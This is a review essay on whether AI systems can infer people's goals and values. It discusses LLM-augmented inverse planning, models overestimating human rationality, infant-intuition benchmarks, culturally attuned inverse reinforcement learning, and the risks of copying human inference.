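Inverse planning requires a researcher to list the possible goals and actions in advance, a practical weakness that human observers don't seem to share. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025) use a language model to generate the list and to estimate how likely each action would be under each hypothesis about what someone wants. Their method then applies Bayes' rule using ordinary arithmetic.

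In one test, a man walks past an open Chinese restaurant to a room where he can see that a Japanese one is closed, then goes back to eat Chinese food. An observer should infer that he likes Japanese food best. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote 20 hypotheses, each with a starting probability of 5%. The combined method raised the right one to 48.4%. When the researchers simply asked GPT-4o for the probabilities, it gave the right hypothesis a probability of 1.2%, below the starting 5%. Two other prompting methods raised the probability that he preferred Chinese food, the food he ended up eating.

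Across ten such walks, the combined method's conclusions correlated at 0.94 with those of an ideal Bayesian observer. Gelpí and colleagues had no human judgments for this task, but they did for a benchmark of 300 household scenes in which the observer has to work out what someone is looking for. People were right 74.0% of the time, the combined method 67.5% and GPT-4 alone 34.0%. But the combined method did better than people (80.4% to 65.0%) when the person in the scene had updated a belief, and much worse (46.6% to 76.7%) when the person held a false one.

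Human observers learn from knowing people which wants are plausible and how people act on them. In these tests, the language model supplied that knowledge. Gelpí and colleagues warn that the model may also supply stereotypes, and Bayes' rule can only weigh hypotheses that have been proposed.

### Do language models expect what people expect?

That knowledge could overstate how rational people are. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Ryan Liu, Jiayi Geng and colleagues, 2024) compared the predictions of GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and other models with a large dataset of human decisions. The predictions were closer to expected value theory than to the choices people made. Under that theory, people always choose the option with the highest average payoff, so everybody would prefer a 50% chance of $24 to a sure $10. Cautious people prefer the $10.

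On a different task, however, Liu and colleagues found that the inferences the models drew from another person's decisions were highly correlated with the inferences people drew. People also tend to assume that others are rational, so the models seem to have learned how people expect others to act rather than how they actually act. An AI system should share the assumption of rationality if it has to anticipate how an onlooker will interpret a colleague's choice, but not if it has to predict what the colleague will do.

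Developers have since replaced all of those models, and evidence on newer ones is less direct. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave several families of language models the experiments that economists and psychologists use to reveal human biases. On tasks about preferences, larger and more advanced models answered more like people. On tasks about beliefs, such as judging probabilities, they often gave the rational answer. The experiments tested the models' own choices, so they do not show whether the models now predict people better. A news item by Priyadarshini, *AI models like ChatGPT and Claude overestimate how smart humans really are*, describes a study of strategic games that suggests the overestimate persists, but this is weak evidence.

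Other researchers have tested machines on what infants seem to know. Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues designed the *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* so that infants and algorithms could watch the same short animations of shapes moving around a grid. An observer first sees a shape behave consistently and then sees an expected or an unexpected ending. Researchers measure how long infants look at the ending and how poorly an algorithm predicted it.

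In *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) tested 11-month-olds over video calls, 26 in one experiment and 58 in another. In both, infants looked longer when an agent abandoned its usual object after the objects had swapped places (p = 0.040 and 0.049), and when an efficient agent took a needless detour (p = 0.016 and 0.008). They showed no reliable sign of expecting a new agent to have its own goal, or an agent to switch goals when its usual object was out of reach. The neural networks did not capture the expectations that the infants did show.

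*Comparing Intuitions about Agents’ Goals, Preferences and Actions*, by Hein and Diepold, came closer to the infants' results with a video transformer, a different kind of neural network, though its errors still revealed problems. All these networks learned from animations of this kind and are much less capable than current systems, so their failures are weak evidence about what AI can do now. The failures do show that a network can learn to predict movements without learning to assume that agents have goals.

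### Learning the values of a group

Most of these systems learned from simulated people. *Culturally-attuned AI* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2025) used 300 real people living in the United States, 190 of whom identified as White and 110 as Latino. Each participant played a cooking game with a computer program, in which the two players made onion soup in separate kitchens. The participant had the easier kitchen and could give up time to pass onions to the program. Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup, and White participants shared 0.14.

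Inverse RL then inferred a reward function for each group. The one for Latino participants gave more weight to the other player having an onion. Agents using it shared more than agents using the one for White participants, both in the original kitchen and in six new layouts. The researchers also applied the reward functions to a different task, in which an agent with a regular income could give money to a poorer one. The agent using the Latino participants' reward function again gave more. For this transfer, the researchers specified by hand that onions and money were both "resources". They did not ask people from the two groups to play the donation game, so we don't know whether the agents were as generous as those people would be.

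It is also unclear whether the agents learned a group's values. The standard deviations of 0.28 and 0.21 imply that the two groups overlapped heavily, and the difference between them was significant only in the first 60-second round. In the second round, participants played in the harder kitchen, and those who got help from the other player shared significantly more in the third. A system trained on a different round would have inferred different values for the same people. Oliveira and colleagues did not measure what participants believed or intended, and they did not pay for delivered soups, so participants gave up little by sharing.

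Moving from onions to money is an example of what de Font-Reaulx calls the value generalisation problem. People care about many outcomes that their behaviour has never involved, and an AI system has to predict those values from the few it has observed. He grants that statistical methods can do this for music, where Spotify has data from millions of listeners, but argues that they will fail in unprecedented situations, such as a new kind of catastrophe.

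De Font-Reaulx's solution is to represent why people want things, by storing values in a network of causes and effects where each outcome gets its value partly from what it leads to. An inverse RL system that observes Miriam getting her flu vaccination may record only that being vaccinated is rewarding to her. If a nasal spray later prevented flu better, that system would keep booking injections, whereas one that had recorded her reason would switch to the spray. He supports the proposal with an argument and a formula but reports no experiment.

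### Should AI copy human inference?

De Font-Reaulx bases his proposal on people's ability to predict what strangers want from very little information. Stojnić and colleagues similarly suggest that engineers who want a machine with an adult's common sense may have to start it with an infant's expectations about agents, either built in or learned. On this view, humans are the only working example of the ability to infer what others value, and their assumptions let them learn a lot from a few choices.

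One argument against using human inference as a model for AI is that people are worse at it than they seem. Even close relatives often misjudge what a patient would want, and a system that copied them would repeat their mistakes for far more people. The 2024 results suggest that language models have already picked up one human error, though nobody intended it. Oliveira and colleagues add that a system that learns a community's values by observation could also learn the community's prejudices, as children do.

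Human observers consider whether a person is ignorant or tempted, and why the person wants something. Engineers have good reason to copy this, because noisy rationality models leave these factors out. They don't have to copy observers' expectations about how often people are ignorant or tempted, since researchers can measure that directly.

To measure it, though, somebody has to decide which choices were errors. Horter and colleagues could do this because their questions had correct answers. They acknowledge that letting a language model overrule people's stated preferences risks paternalism, but reply that they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological experiments have found people to be less rational. That defence is strong for the Linda problem but weaker for matters of taste. Their list of human biases includes a disproportionate liking for immediate rewards. A model using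 that list might discount a man's choice of £25 now over £80 in 100 days, even if he needs the money for rent due on Friday.
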